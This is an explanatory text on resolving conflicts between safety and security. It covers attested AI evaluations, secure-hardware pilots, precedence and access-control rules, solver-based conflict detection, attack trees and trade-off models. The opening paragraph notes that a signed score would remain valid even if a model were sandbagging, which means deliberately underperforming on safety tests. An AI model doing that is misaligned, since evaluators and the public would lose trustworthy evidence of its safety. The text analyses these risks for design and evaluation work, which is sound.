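The signature shows that this program graded 37 of this model's answers as harmful. If the questions are a random sample of some larger set, the model's rate of harmful answers on that set is probably between 2.7 and 5.1 percent. The signature doesn't show that the questions covered the right dangers or that the grading was accurate. It would be equally valid if the model were sandbagging and its score were misleadingly good.

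The signature also doesn't show that customers get the same model. To show that, the service would have to attest to the same fingerprint whenever it answers them. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version is running is feasible with current methods. Identical weights can behave differently under different instructions or filters, so the fingerprint should cover those too. Each security patch to the model then changes the fingerprint and invalidates the old score, so the maintenance conflict arises here as well.

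A certifier could check training data without seeing it by asking a program in secure hardware, for example, how many images show wheelchair users. But exact counts can expose people. One query might count 41 melanoma patients in a hospital's data, and a second might count 40 after excluding everyone born on a certain day in a certain town. If only one person in the data fits that description, the certifier can infer that this person has melanoma. The program should therefore add noise to its counts or refuse such narrow queries. Zero-knowledge proofs can also certify how training was done. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes one kind that shows the developer applied differential privacy at every training step.

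### Pilots and costs

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners announced the first double-blind test of a proprietary model. The nonprofit AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside secure hardware, using separate sets of unpublished safety questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers. A 2024 trial had used only public stand-ins for the model and the questions.

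MINT Research reports that the pilot fell short of the worked example in two ways. AVERI could not inspect all of the code because some of it was proprietary, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust the company they were testing. Physical control of the machines is another concern. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts signing keys from secure processors by tapping their memory connections with equipment costing less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key could forge an attestation, so an audit is more credible if a third party houses the hardware.

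Secure hardware slows a model down moderately. The pilot's technical report puts the overhead below 5 percent, but *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports a 13 to 27 percent loss of throughput on newer chips. This slowdown matters little for a test that runs once, and the pilot's main expenses were the legal agreements and code review.

Zero-knowledge proofs are much slower. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. For 1,000 multiple-choice questions at one run each, the developer would need four and a half days on one machine and the auditor about 40 minutes. These times are tolerable for certification but too long for a chat service. The paper's own method takes milliseconds because it checks only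 a sample of neurons. But each check reveals some of the weights, so frequent audits would gradually leak the model.

In the Gemini pilot, both sides kept their secrets, but the public learned little about the model's safety. AVERI reported its results to Google confidentially, and nobody published a score. The hardware could have released a signed score without exposing any weights or questions.

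## Rules about which requirement comes first

A **precedence rule** determines in advance which requirement takes priority in a conflict. Google and the evaluators could negotiate beforehand what the Gemini test would reveal, but nobody has time to negotiate when a stranger asks an electronic door to unlock during a fire alarm. The door's designers have to decide ahead of time how it will respond, and they can use a precedence rule to do so.

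Some precedence rules are **global**. The best known, "safety always wins", is easy to remember and check. But it applies equally to every request, no matter how much harm an impostor could do with that request.

A rule can instead depend on the **action or mode**. Waymo's rule depends on the action, because it lets anyone stop a car but checks who wants to drive it. A rule that depends on the mode could settle a disagreement that Menon and Vidalis describe in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*. After an attack, security staff typically want to isolate the compromised system at once, while safety engineers first want to bring everything connected to it into a safe state. For a hacked robotaxi, safety could come first while the car is moving and security once it has parked.

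Other rules **give the decision to a particular person**. On the Germanwings plane, the pilot inside the cockpit had the final say over whether the door opened. Such a rule can work in situations the designers didn't foresee, but only if that person is available and fit to decide.

### What standards require

Nuclear guidance sets the clearest order of priority. *Computer Security of Instrumentation and Control Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, published in 2018 by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, says that when safety and security conflict, the operator should keep the design chosen for safety, provided that the operator also looks for a compatible way to meet the security requirement. Other security measures should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and they should not consist only of instructions to staff for long. The guidance adds that "the absence of a security solution should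 never be accepted".

This order is narrower than a rule that safety always comes first. The IAEA also repeats that safety and security measures should not compromise each other, and acknowledges that there is no international consensus on a single ranking of safety and security consequences.

Nuclear regulators from 17 countries took a similar position in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Consensus Position on the Impact of Cyber Security Features on Digital Instrumentation* (2022). They say a security feature should not "inhibit, override or deactivate" a safety function, as an antivirus program might by blocking part of a reactor's protection system. Safety engineers may include a design feature that creates a known vulnerability only if it offers a clear safety benefit, and they must consider how to compensate for the vulnerability. Where safety and security requirements for transmitting data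 conflict, the regulators ask engineers only to give a technical justification for their decision.

IEC 62859, a standard reproduced in IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2020), is meant to avoid conflicts while fitting security into systems "fundamentally tailored for safety". In *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019) warn that engineers could misread it to mean that they should consider security only after agreeing on a safety architecture. Engineers can give safety priority without working on it first. If security engineers join late, designs that satisfy both requirements may no longer be affordable.

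Outside the nuclear industry, most standards ask for coordination and leave the outcome open:

- **Industrial control.** The technical report IEC TR 63069, or IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), gives guidance on using the main safety and security standards together. It places both risk assessments within a higher-level one and provides for trade-off analysis there. A later specification, IEC's *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020), included a clause on resolving conflicts, but IEC withdrew it in January 2025.
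- **Medical devices.** AAMI (2019), a US association for medical instrumentation, describes its report TIR57 as guidance on managing security risks within the safety process that the standard ISO 14971 requires. This may favor safety in practice, but it isn't a rule for conflicts.
- **Cars.** ISO 26262 requires carmakers to maintain communication between their safety and cybersecurity teams. ISO/SAE 21434 has engineers rate an attack's effects on safety, finances, operation and privacy separately. Neither standard ranks safety and security, so a carmaker can follow both and still not know whether the doors should unlock after a rollover.
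- **AI.** NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists safety, security and privacy among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and leaves trade-offs between them to the context. The EU's AI Act asks providers of high-risk systems to consider how its requirements interact and to find "an appropriate balance".

Nuclear guidance can be more definite partly because the safe action, such as shutting down the reactor, is often known in advance, and few outsiders can get near the controls. A robotaxi operates among strangers all day, and stopping is sometimes the wrong response. Nuclear plants may lose some of this advantage as they adopt new technology. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025) describes a revision of the 2018 guidance, which the agency aims to publish in 2029. The revision will cover artificial intelligence and may clarify how computer security relates to safety.

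The *Code of Practice* on cyber security and safety from the IET, a British engineering institution, requires the business "to make a conscious decision on how to proceed" when the two conflict. It does not set which comes first. Ferguson, a security risk analyst, describes the code as calling for negotiated trade-offs, and notes that both disciplines have representatives on company boards, where business decisions can settle their differences.

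A board is a better choice than a specialist for deciding which requirement comes first. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019) argues that an expert in one field is unlikely to have the oversight and authority to judge effects in the other. It also notes that safety teams are often larger than security teams, whose engineers may not be able to attend as many meetings. Negotiations between the two teams may therefore favor safety for reasons unrelated to the risks. However, a board can only set general rules, such as how a type of door should behave, so it can't decide whether to open a particular door during a fire.

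### The argument for "safety first"

According to Johnson and Kelly, safety often takes precedence when engineers develop safety-critical systems, and people agree more readily on what counts as harm in safety than in security. The case for making this a general rule can be set out as follows:

1. Safety requirements protect lives, security requirements protect property and information, and lives matter more.
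2. Breaching the safety requirement causes certain harm, while the harm from breaching the security requirement is speculative.
3. The system can tell a real emergency from an attack.
4. Safety should therefore win every conflict.

Few people would dispute that lives matter more than property, but ranking safety above security for this reason relies on a weak assumption, that security protects only property and information. StJohn-Green and Wetherill describe an attack on a Triconex safety system, a controller that shuts down an industrial process when the process becomes dangerous. The attackers apparently made a mistake that set off the system's own integrity checks. StJohn-Green and Wetherill argue that anyone who invested so much in disabling a safety system would have had a wider goal, such as causing a major accident.

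A defender of "safety first" can reply that keeping those attackers out was itself a safety requirement, because a breach could have killed people. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018) takes a similar approach, giving safety hazards priority over attacks that can't cause a catastrophe but not over attacks that can. This is more defensible than ranking requirements by which profession they come from, but it doesn't settle cases where lives are at stake on both sides, as with the Germanwings cockpit door.

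When engineers choose the rule, safety and security harms are both only possibilities, although the claim that **safety harm is certain and security harm speculative** is plausible during an emergency, when someone is visibly trapped. Suppose a hospital has 20 fire alarms a year, and in one of every 200 alarms a rescuer without a key needs to get through the door of the drug storeroom. A door that unlocks at every alarm would help a rescuer once in ten years, and in the same period it would be open to thieves 199 times without helping anyone. The safety benefit is far from certain, but the hospital might reasonably accept this because a death is much worse than stolen drugs.

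The rule also changes the likelihood of an attack. Menon and Vidalis point out that risk is usually calculated by multiplying the likelihood of a failure by its consequence, on the assumption that the two are independent. But attackers are more likely to act when they have more to gain. If every alarm unlocks the drug store, for example, an attacker has a reason to set off a false one.

A rule that safety always comes first assumes that the system can tell an emergency from an attack, but thieves who know the rule can fake an emergency. The designer can make this harder, for instance by requiring both smoke and heat rather than just a pulled alarm handle. An unknown rescuer can still get in, because the system checks for a fire rather than a person's identity. However, it will respond later to a fire that produces smoke long before heat. The designer can also argue that a faked emergency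 isn't a serious problem when the attacker gains little from it, as when protesters stopped empty robotaxis with traffic cones.

IET's *Position statement on security, safety and ISA* points out that safety depends partly on security, so a rule that always sacrificed security could make a system less safe.

Another objection to always putting safety first is that privacy is a legal right, so an engineer can't just rank it below safety. In the EU, the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both private life and personal data. But the right to data protection isn't absolute, and the GDPR permits the use of personal data where this is necessary to protect someone's life. A paramedic who needs an unconscious patient's allergy list has a strong case under that provision, but a carmaker that records its passengers' conversations in case of a crash does not. The intrusion must be necessary and proportionate,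 and a rule that safety always comes first omits that test.

"Safety first" is therefore a good default when lives are at stake on only one side and an attacker would gain little by faking the emergency, but it is much weaker as a rule for every conflict.

### How access-control software combines rules

Software needs an exact version of a precedence rule. XACML, a standard language for access-control policies, lets designers write separate rules and then choose a **combining rule** that settles disagreements between them. Three common ones are:

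- **Deny-overrides:** one "deny" outweighs any number of "permits".
- **Permit-overrides:** one "permit" outweighs any number of "denies".
- **First-applicable:** the software goes down the list and obeys the first rule that applies.

Suppose the fire alarm is sounding, and someone outside the hospital's drug store asks for the door to be unlocked because a pharmacist has collapsed inside. The person has no badge. The policy contains two rules:

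- **Fire rule:** permit unlocking if the fire alarm is on.
- **Identity rule:** deny unlocking if the person has no valid badge.

The table compares this request with three others. First-applicable is shown with the fire rule at the top of the list.

| Situation | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm, no badge | Locked | Locked | Locked |
| Alarm, valid badge | Unlocked | Unlocked | Unlocked |
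| Alarm, no badge | Locked | Unlocked | Unlocked |
| Alarm system not responding, no badge | Locked | Error | Error |

The choice of combining rule makes no difference in the first two rows, where only one of the rules applies. It matters in the third row, where the rules conflict. If the designer put the identity rule first, first-applicable would give the same results as deny-overrides in all four rows.

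The errors in the last row matter because a fire can destroy the alarm's wiring. The software then can't determine whether the fire rule applies, and XACML returns "indeterminate" instead of a decision. The software that controls the lock then determines whether the door fails open or closed. A designer who chose permit-overrides for safety could therefore still have a door that stays locked in a serious fire. Designers have to choose the combining rule and the lock's response to errors together.

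First-applicable can also express exceptions. Suppose the hospital adds a lockdown rule that denies all requests when guards have reported an armed intruder. It wants this rule to outrank the fire rule, which should in turn outrank the identity rule. Permit-overrides would let the fire rule override the lockdown rule, and deny-overrides would let the identity rule override the fire rule. Listing the three rules in the desired order and using first-applicable gives the right result. But because the order now matters, an engineer who inserts a new rule in the wrong place can reverse a safety decision without changing any existing rule.

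### Ranked rulebooks

Combining rules settle whether to permit an action, but they don't compare alternatives. A driverless car usually has several possible paths, each of which may break some rule slightly. Andrea Censi and colleagues (2019), working with the self-driving company nuTonomy, proposed **rulebooks** to compare such paths. Each rule in a rulebook gives every outcome a score for how badly it violates the rule, and some rules rank above others. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule on which A does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which A does better. If pedestrian safety ranks above lane keeping, and lane keeping above speed, a car can cross a lane marking to avoid hitting a pedestrian but not to save a few seconds.

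The same method can handle the request at the drug store. The safety score is the number of minutes the pharmacist waits for help, and the security score is the number of minutes an unverified person spends inside unwatched. These scores are invented for illustration.

| Action | Safety score | Security score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the door locked until a guard checks the person's identity | 4 | 0 |
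| Unlock the door | 0 | 10 |
| Unlock the door and send a guard | 0 | 2 |

If safety ranks higher, the best action is to unlock the door and send a guard, because both ways of unlocking are equally safe and sending a guard is more secure. Permit-overrides would unlock the door without checking for this better option. If security ranks higher, the door stays locked. If the designer leaves the two rules unranked, the rulebook still eliminates unlocking without a guard, because sending one is better for security and no worse for safety. But it doesn't rank the remaining two actions, so a person or another rule has to decide between them.

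Strict ranking has the odd consequence that a tiny gain in safety outweighs a large loss in security. If alerting the guard delays unlocking by one second, unlocking without a guard is slightly better for safety, so the rulebook ranks it higher even though an unverified person would spend eight more minutes unwatched. The designer can avoid this by counting only waiting time beyond the first five seconds, but then has to justify choosing five seconds.

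Ranking the rules determines what to do about a given estimate of the danger, but the system still needs evidence to make that estimate. The four minutes of waiting matter only if there really is a pharmacist inside, and keeping the door locked harms nobody if the person outside is lying.

### Compensating the side that loses

Menon and Vidalis propose using **defense in depth**, the overlapping layers of protection that safety and security engineers both already rely on, to reduce the harm from putting one requirement first. When a designer resolves a conflict in favor of safety, an additional layer of security can address the vulnerability this creates, and the reverse applies when the designer favors security. If a hospital's drug store unlocks during a fire alarm, the hospital can keep the most dangerous drugs in a locked cabinet inside and send a guard to watch the door.

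The IAEA's rule works the same way but is stricter because it requires a security risk analysis and an acceptable remaining risk. Without these requirements, a designer could add a warning sign and count it as a layer.

Compensation is better than precedence alone because it doesn't treat the losing requirement as worthless. However, extra layers protect less against attackers than against accidents. Suppose the guard and the cabinet each fail to stop a thief one time in ten. If the failures are independent, a thief gets past both one time in 100. But a thief who sets off the fire alarm may draw the guard into the evacuation. If the guard then fails nine times in ten, the thief succeeds nine times in 100. StJohn-Green and Wetherill warn that an adversary may undermine the assumed independence of the layers in industrial plants. The hospital should therefore assign a guard who has no duties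 in an evacuation.

Extra layers can also create new weaknesses. The IAEA notes that adding redundant and diverse subsystems for safety gives attackers more targets. The Nuclear Energy Agency recommends checking whether a security feature is worth the complexity it adds. In machine learning, a new defense may weaken an existing one, as when a watermark makes a model less robust.

A compensating layer may also move the conflict instead of removing it. If the locked cabinet contains a drug that the collapsed pharmacist needs, the rescuer faces the same problem there. Keeping emergency medicines outside the cabinet would help only in emergencies the hospital has anticipated.

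No safeguard can undo a death or the theft of model weights, so an extra safeguard against these losses has to act before they occur, as a guard does when stopping a thief at the exit. If none can, the designer has to choose which risk to accept or redesign the system.

Menon and Vidalis proposed a case study to find out how far additional layers can accommodate both safety and security requirements, but their paper reports no test. Adding layers is a sensible design principle, but whether it works in a particular system depends on whether the added layer still functions under the conditions that caused the conflict.

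## Methods for finding conflicts and weighing trade-offs

A precedence rule helps only with conflicts that somebody has noticed. In a system with hundreds of requirements from different teams, two conflicting requirements may be in separate documents. Engineers can use software to search for such conflicts. If no design fully satisfies both requirements, they also need a way to compare the available designs.

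### Requirements as logical clauses

Nigam and colleagues demonstrate the basic technique on an emergency door, which raises the same conflict as the hospital's drug store. They rewrite each requirement as a clause about true-or-false signals. One clause requires the door to unlock if there is a fire, and the other requires it to lock if the person is not authenticated.

Software can first find requirements that mention the same signal, in this case the state of the lock. A **solver**, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of clauses, then checks whether the requirements conflict. Here it finds a conflict when there is a fire and the person is unauthenticated, because the door must then be both locked and unlocked.

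Engineers have to give the solver the situation as well as the two rules, because the rules alone don't contradict each other when there is no fire. They add two clauses, "there is a fire" and "the person is not authenticated". All four clauses can't be true together, and many solvers then return an **unsatisfiable core**, a set of clauses that can't all hold. If the core is as small as possible, dropping any one clause from it removes the contradiction, much like the second test in the definition of a conflict.

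Nigam and colleagues repair the rules by locking the door against unauthenticated people only when there is no fire, and the solver can confirm that this removes the contradiction. But it would also accept the opposite repair, in which a fire unlocks the door only for authenticated people, so people have to choose which resolution to use.

Translating requirements into clauses by hand is slow. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a language model translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine several times, then used a solver to check whether the versions meant the same thing. The versions differed in meaning for 12 requirements. A temperature range of 33 to 40°C, for example, leaves open whether exactly 33°C is allowed.

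The solver found no inconsistency among the 64 requirements, but this is weak evidence that they never conflict. The solver checked only whether all of them could hold in at least one state of the machine, and the two door rules would pass that check. Hall and Eiers also planted 256 faults and detected 249 by comparing each altered requirement with the correct version, which engineers looking for an unknown fault don't have.

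SAT-LLM, which also combines a language model with a solver, was tested on finding conflicts directly. According to *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025), it found 80 percent of them and raised no false alarms.

### A chemical plant and a factory

*Conflict Analysis and Resolution of Safety and Security Boundary Conditions* (Agbo and Mehrpouyan, 2022) applies a solver to the Tennessee Eastman plant, a simulated chemical process that researchers often use to study control systems. Each of the plant's safety requirements is written as a range, such as 24 to 30 percent for the feed of one ingredient, and each end of the range becomes a true-or-false variable.

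Agbo and Mehrpouyan then simulated 50 hours of production under each of three disturbances: a sudden change in the ratio of two ingredients, random variation in the temperature of the cooling water, and a slow drift in the chemical reaction. One ingredient's feed exceeded its upper limit in all three simulations. When a variable has to be both true and false, the solver traces the contradiction back through its earlier choices, and the resulting graph shows which limits the plant has broken. To resolve the conflict, they say nobody should activate these disturbances during production.

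That is possible in a simulation, where the user switches disturbances on. In a real plant, cooling water varies even when no one intends it to, and an attacker who causes the variation won't follow the rule. The simulation had also revealed the broken limits before the solver ran, and a broken limit is not in itself a conflict between safety and security requirements. Agbo and Mehrpouyan mention a real conflict but leave it for future work. Security may require shutting the plant down during an attack, while safety requires it to keep running as long as its readings are within limits.

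Sun and colleagues (2023) offer a definition that fits such cases better. Under it, two requirements contradict each other if both must be met at the same time and they either demand opposite actions or states from the same object or put the same steps in different orders. A search for opposite actions would miss the dispute over whether to isolate a hacked system before or after making it safe, because both teams want the same two steps and disagree about their order.

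To find contradictions, engineers write every requirement in a fixed sentence pattern so that software can group those with the same subject and object. Analysts then judge whether the verbs are opposites, such as "receive" and "refuse". Two requirements with opposite verbs can conflict if at least one always applies. If both are conditional, someone has to judge whether both conditions can occur at the same time.

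Sun and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated factory with two driverless carts. One requirement is that the first cart accept data from the second after a minor collision. Another is that it refuse that data if hackers have taken over the second cart. The paper labels both as safety requirements, but its list also contains a security requirement to refuse the data, which would produce a safety-security conflict. Requiring refusal is flawed because the first cart is supposed to learn about the takeover from data the second cart sends, and a hacker in control of that cart could leave the warning out.

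The method takes a lot of work. A partial analysis of two risks produced 35 requirements, which form 595 possible pairs, and 1,000 requirements would form almost 500,000. Grouping reduces the number of pairs analysts have to examine. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions can still miss contradictions.

### What fault and attack trees leave out

A **fault tree** shows how small failures combine into a large one, and an **attack tree** shows how an attacker's steps combine into a successful attack. Both connect events through AND gates, which require all the events below them, and OR gates, which require only one. In such a tree, an additional failure or attack step can never prevent the event at the top.

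Kolb and colleagues found that standard fault and attack trees cannot express antagonism between safety and security because they lack a NOT gate. For example, an unlocked door lets a burglar in but also prevents people from being trapped in a fire. With a NOT gate, an engineer can connect "door unlocked" directly to the burglary and "door not unlocked" to people being trapped in the fire. Only five of the fourteen methods in their survey could represent all four relations between safety and security.

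Kolb and colleagues also modeled the door in Event-B, a language for proving that a design has certain properties. The door could satisfy both requirements only under the extra assumption that a fire and a burglary never happen at once. An unrealistic assumption like this shows the engineer where the conflict is.

Some trees include defenses. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Diale and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a ground-based satellite control system that an Argentine company was developing. It lists 22 combinations of failures and attacks that could disrupt communication with a satellite, and finds no effective defense against six. This kind of analysis helps find gaps, but it records only what each defense blocks, so it wouldn't reveal that a login check delays an operator who urgently needs to move a satellite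 out of the way of debris.

### Four ways to weigh a trade-off

Once engineers have found a conflict, they can compare designs in several ways:

| Method | Inputs | Steps | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal graph | Goals, design options, and judgments of how each option affects each goal | Link options to goals and trace the effects | The goals that each option helps or harms |
| Architecture trade-off review | A proposed design, and scenarios ranked by the people it affects | Walk through each scenario and note which design choices matter | Risks, and choices that affect several requirements |
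| Pareto comparison | Several designs, scored separately on each requirement | Remove every design that another one beats | A shortlist |
| Expected-loss model | The probability and harm of each outcome under each design | Multiply each probability by its harm and add the results | One number per design |

A **goal graph** is useful early on, when engineers know the direction of an effect but not its size. Nigam and colleagues use a related diagram that breaks a safety claim into smaller claims and the evidence for them. In one of their examples, an attacker might set off an airbag. A check that ignores suspicious commands would help prevent this but might also stop the airbag from inflating in a crash, so the safety team has to review the change.

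Nigam and colleagues also quantify confidence in the safety claim. Suppose the safety team assigns 0.70 to belief, 0.20 to disbelief and 0.10 to uncertainty, and nobody has assessed security. They then divide belief and disbelief by 1 + *w*, where *w* is the importance of security, and add the remainder to uncertainty. With *w* = 2, belief falls to 0.23 and uncertainty rises to 0.70. If a security assessment instead finds the risk acceptable, belief rises to 0.90. These results depend heavily on *w*, which somebody has to choose.

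An **architecture trade-off review** brings the affected people together to examine one design in detail. The best-known version is the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. For a car that must obey a stop command within 100 milliseconds, the participants might discuss a genuine command on a busy network and then a forged one. They would record the length of the signature check as a trade-off point because it matters in both scenarios. The review depends on who attends, because nobody will raise the possibility of a forged command if no security engineer is there.

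An **expected-loss model** gives the most definite answer but needs the most information. The earlier calculation of when to check a responder's identity was one such model. It required measuring a blocked lane, a stolen car and a delayed ambulance in the same units of harm.

### A Pareto comparison of confidence scores

In a **Pareto comparison**, one design dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Engineers can discard dominated designs without deciding which measure matters more. The designs that remain form the Pareto front.

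Suppose the provider of the skin lesion classifier has to decide how much of each confidence score to reveal. Physicians have time to review 100 of every 1,000 images. The provider compares its options on two measures and wants both to be low. The first is the number of missed handovers, which are wrong answers that no physician reviews. The second is the fidelity of the copy an attacker can make with a fixed number of queries. The numbers are invented for illustration.

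| Confidence output | Missed handovers per 1,000 images | Fidelity of a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| None (label only) | 35 | 80% |
| Three bands | 12 | 86% |
| One decimal | 15 | 91% |
| Full score | 9 | 99% |

Reporting confidence in three bands can dominate rounding it to one decimal, with both fewer missed handovers and a worse copy of the model, if the provider puts the edge of a band where the hospital starts referring images, say at 97 percent. Rounding to one decimal turns both 96 and 99.9 percent into 1.0, so the hospital can't tell which of the two images to refer.

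None of the other three settings is better than another on both measures. Moving from labels to three bands prevents 23 missed handovers and makes the copy 6 percentage points more faithful. Moving from bands to full scores prevents only 3 more and makes the copy another 13 points more faithful. Bands look like a good compromise, but the table alone can't show that they are the right choice.

To choose, somebody has to decide how many missed handovers would be as bad as one extra point of fidelity. Call this number *v*. The total harm is then

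missed handovers + *v* × fidelity in percentage points.

Full scores are best if *v* is below 0.23, three bands if it is between 0.23 and 3.8, and labels alone if it is above 3.8. No test of the model can determine *v*. A patient whose melanoma might go unreviewed would probably want *v* close to zero, but the provider may prefer a higher value because it loses business if someone copies the model.

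The comparison also depends on accurate measurements. In a test on 1,000 images, the difference between 12 and 15 missed handovers could easily be due to chance, so the provider should test more images before ruling out the one-decimal setting. The fidelity figures apply only to an attacker with that number of queries. Against a simple model, Tramèr and colleagues reached over 99 percent fidelity from labels alone. If an attacker could do the same here, fidelity would be about 99 percent at every setting, and returning full scores would dominate the other settings.

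### Attackers respond to the design

The likelihood of an attack depends on the design, as with the drug store that unlocks at every alarm. Nigam and colleagues warn that calculations based on the probability of faults no longer make sense once they have to include attacks.

A **game model** accounts for this by letting the designer move first and the attacker pick the best response. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes* (2025) uses this order because defenders usually install defenses before an attack. It then looks for the Pareto front between the defender's costs and the attacker's.

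Suppose a useful copy of the skin classifier costs an attacker $20,000 to make if the provider returns labels, $8,000 if it returns three bands and $100 if it returns full scores. An attacker who would gain $5,000 from the copy attacks only if the provider returns full scores. One who would gain $10,000 also attacks if it returns bands, and one who would gain $25,000 attacks in every case. An expected-loss model with a fixed 10 percent chance of attack would not capture these differences. But to use the game model, the provider has to guess the attacker's payoff. If it guesses $5,000 and the true figure is $10,000, it will choose bands, believing they prevent copying, and the attacker will copy the model anyway. An attacker who wants the copy to search for dangerous errors may not care about money at all.

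What the attacker can observe also matters. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) gives the example of a system with two components, each with a 50 percent chance of failing. The attacker can shut the system down by attacking a failed component, at a cost of 10 units per attack.

| Attacker's budget | Chance of success if failures are hidden | Chance of success if failures are visible |
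|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 75% |
| 20 | 75% | 75% |

An attacker who can see which component has failed needs half the budget for a 75 percent chance of success. A status display that helps maintenance staff could therefore also help an attacker, unless the designer restricts who can see it. Even this small example has 256 possible strategies when failures are visible, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg developed a fast method for finding the best strategies in larger systems.

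*Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) applies game models to machine learning systems, treating the privacy and fairness regulators as separate players with their own aims. It doesn't cover physical safety.

### Lives, secrets and privacy on one scale

The car cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 rates safety, financial, operational and privacy harm separately rather than combining them. Each rating is negligible, moderate, major or severe (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020, *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*). In the standard's example, an attack that makes a car's headlights go out unexpectedly at night is rated major for safety and operation, but negligible for finances and privacy.

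Adding up such ratings can be misleading. Suppose one design risks a severe safety harm and no privacy harm, while another risks a major harm of each kind. If the four levels, from none to severe, count as 0, 1, 2 and 3, the totals are 3 and 4, so the first design looks better. If they count as 0, 1, 10 and 100, the totals are 100 and 20, so the second looks better. The labels give only an order, so they can't establish which set of numbers is right or whether a major loss of privacy is as bad as a major injury.

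Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg also objects to merging safety and security into a single measure. A Pareto comparison postpones the merging until the dominated designs have been removed. This leaves fewer designs to argue about, but somebody still has to choose among them.

### Who decides, and what they write down

Many companies may never make a formal comparison of safety and security requirements. Tahara, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicts Between PSIRT and Safety Teams*, questioned seven people at five large Japanese suppliers of industrial products. (A PSIRT handles security problems in a company's products.) Some said that safety and security rarely clashed. Tahara and colleagues attribute this partly to the teams assessing risks separately and to security staff finding it hard to argue once somebody raises a safety risk.

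In many of the companies, safety analysis began early in planning, while security came up only after the product's functions had been settled. One security leader wanted to encrypt communications but couldn't risk even a moment's interruption. As a compromise, the team aimed to use hashing, which would detect altered data but not keep it secret. A safety leader said that changing a product after it had shipped required expensive retesting for certification.

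The study had only seven participants, five of whom worked in security and one of whom led a safety team, so it is better evidence of how security staff experience these disputes than of how often safety wrongly prevails. Tahara and colleagues propose that teams take each conflict to a shared forum, under a management policy that gives safety and security equal weight. The companies had not tried this, so the interviews can't show whether it works.

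For the skin classifier, the provider shouldn't choose *v* alone, because patients bear the harm of missed handovers. The hospital should take part and be able to reject a setting that misses too many. A useful record of the decision would include:

- the conflict, and the situation in which it arises;
- the options they considered, their scores, and who measured them;
- the value of *v* and who agreed to it;
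- who accepted the remaining risks;
- what would reopen the decision, such as a better attack or a retrained model.

Dantas and colleagues propose writing security arguments in a logical language, so that engineers can use software to find which parts an update affects. For instance, they could check whether a new security measure breaks a safety assumption about the maximum delay. The software can check only assumptions that somebody has written down.

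### How well the methods work

Most of the evidence comes from textbook examples and simulated plants without learned components. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg tested the Pareto method on a model of an oil pipeline. Soltani and colleagues studied a real company's system, but their analysis included no learned component. Hall and Eiers used a language model to examine requirements, which is different from analyzing a machine that depends on one. Def\Con, which predicts conflicts between machine learning defenses, was tested on image classifiers, but it doesn't weigh the harms.

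Methods based on clauses are especially hard to apply to learned components. Consider the rule "if a pedestrian is ahead, the car brakes". The car's only signal for this is whether its detector reports a pedestrian. If engineers write the rule in terms of that signal, a solver can find it consistent with every other requirement even though the car hits people the detector misses. If they write it in terms of actual pedestrians, the solver can always return the case of a missed detection, which they already knew was possible. They need to test the detector to find out how often it misses people.

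None of these studies measured whether engineers who used a method made better decisions than engineers who didn't. Kolb and colleagues surveyed research up to 2020 and found no large case studies and no Pareto analyses of trade-offs between safety and security. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing detection methods by the share of real contradictions they find and the effort they take. Researchers could do this by giving several teams the same requirements with known conflicts hidden among them.

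Methods for weighing trade-offs are harder to test because there is no agreed correct value of *v*. Researchers could check whether a method keeps teams from choosing dominated designs. They could also ask patients and physicians, before anyone sees the results, how many missed handovers they would accept, then compare how well each method leads teams to designs within those limits.
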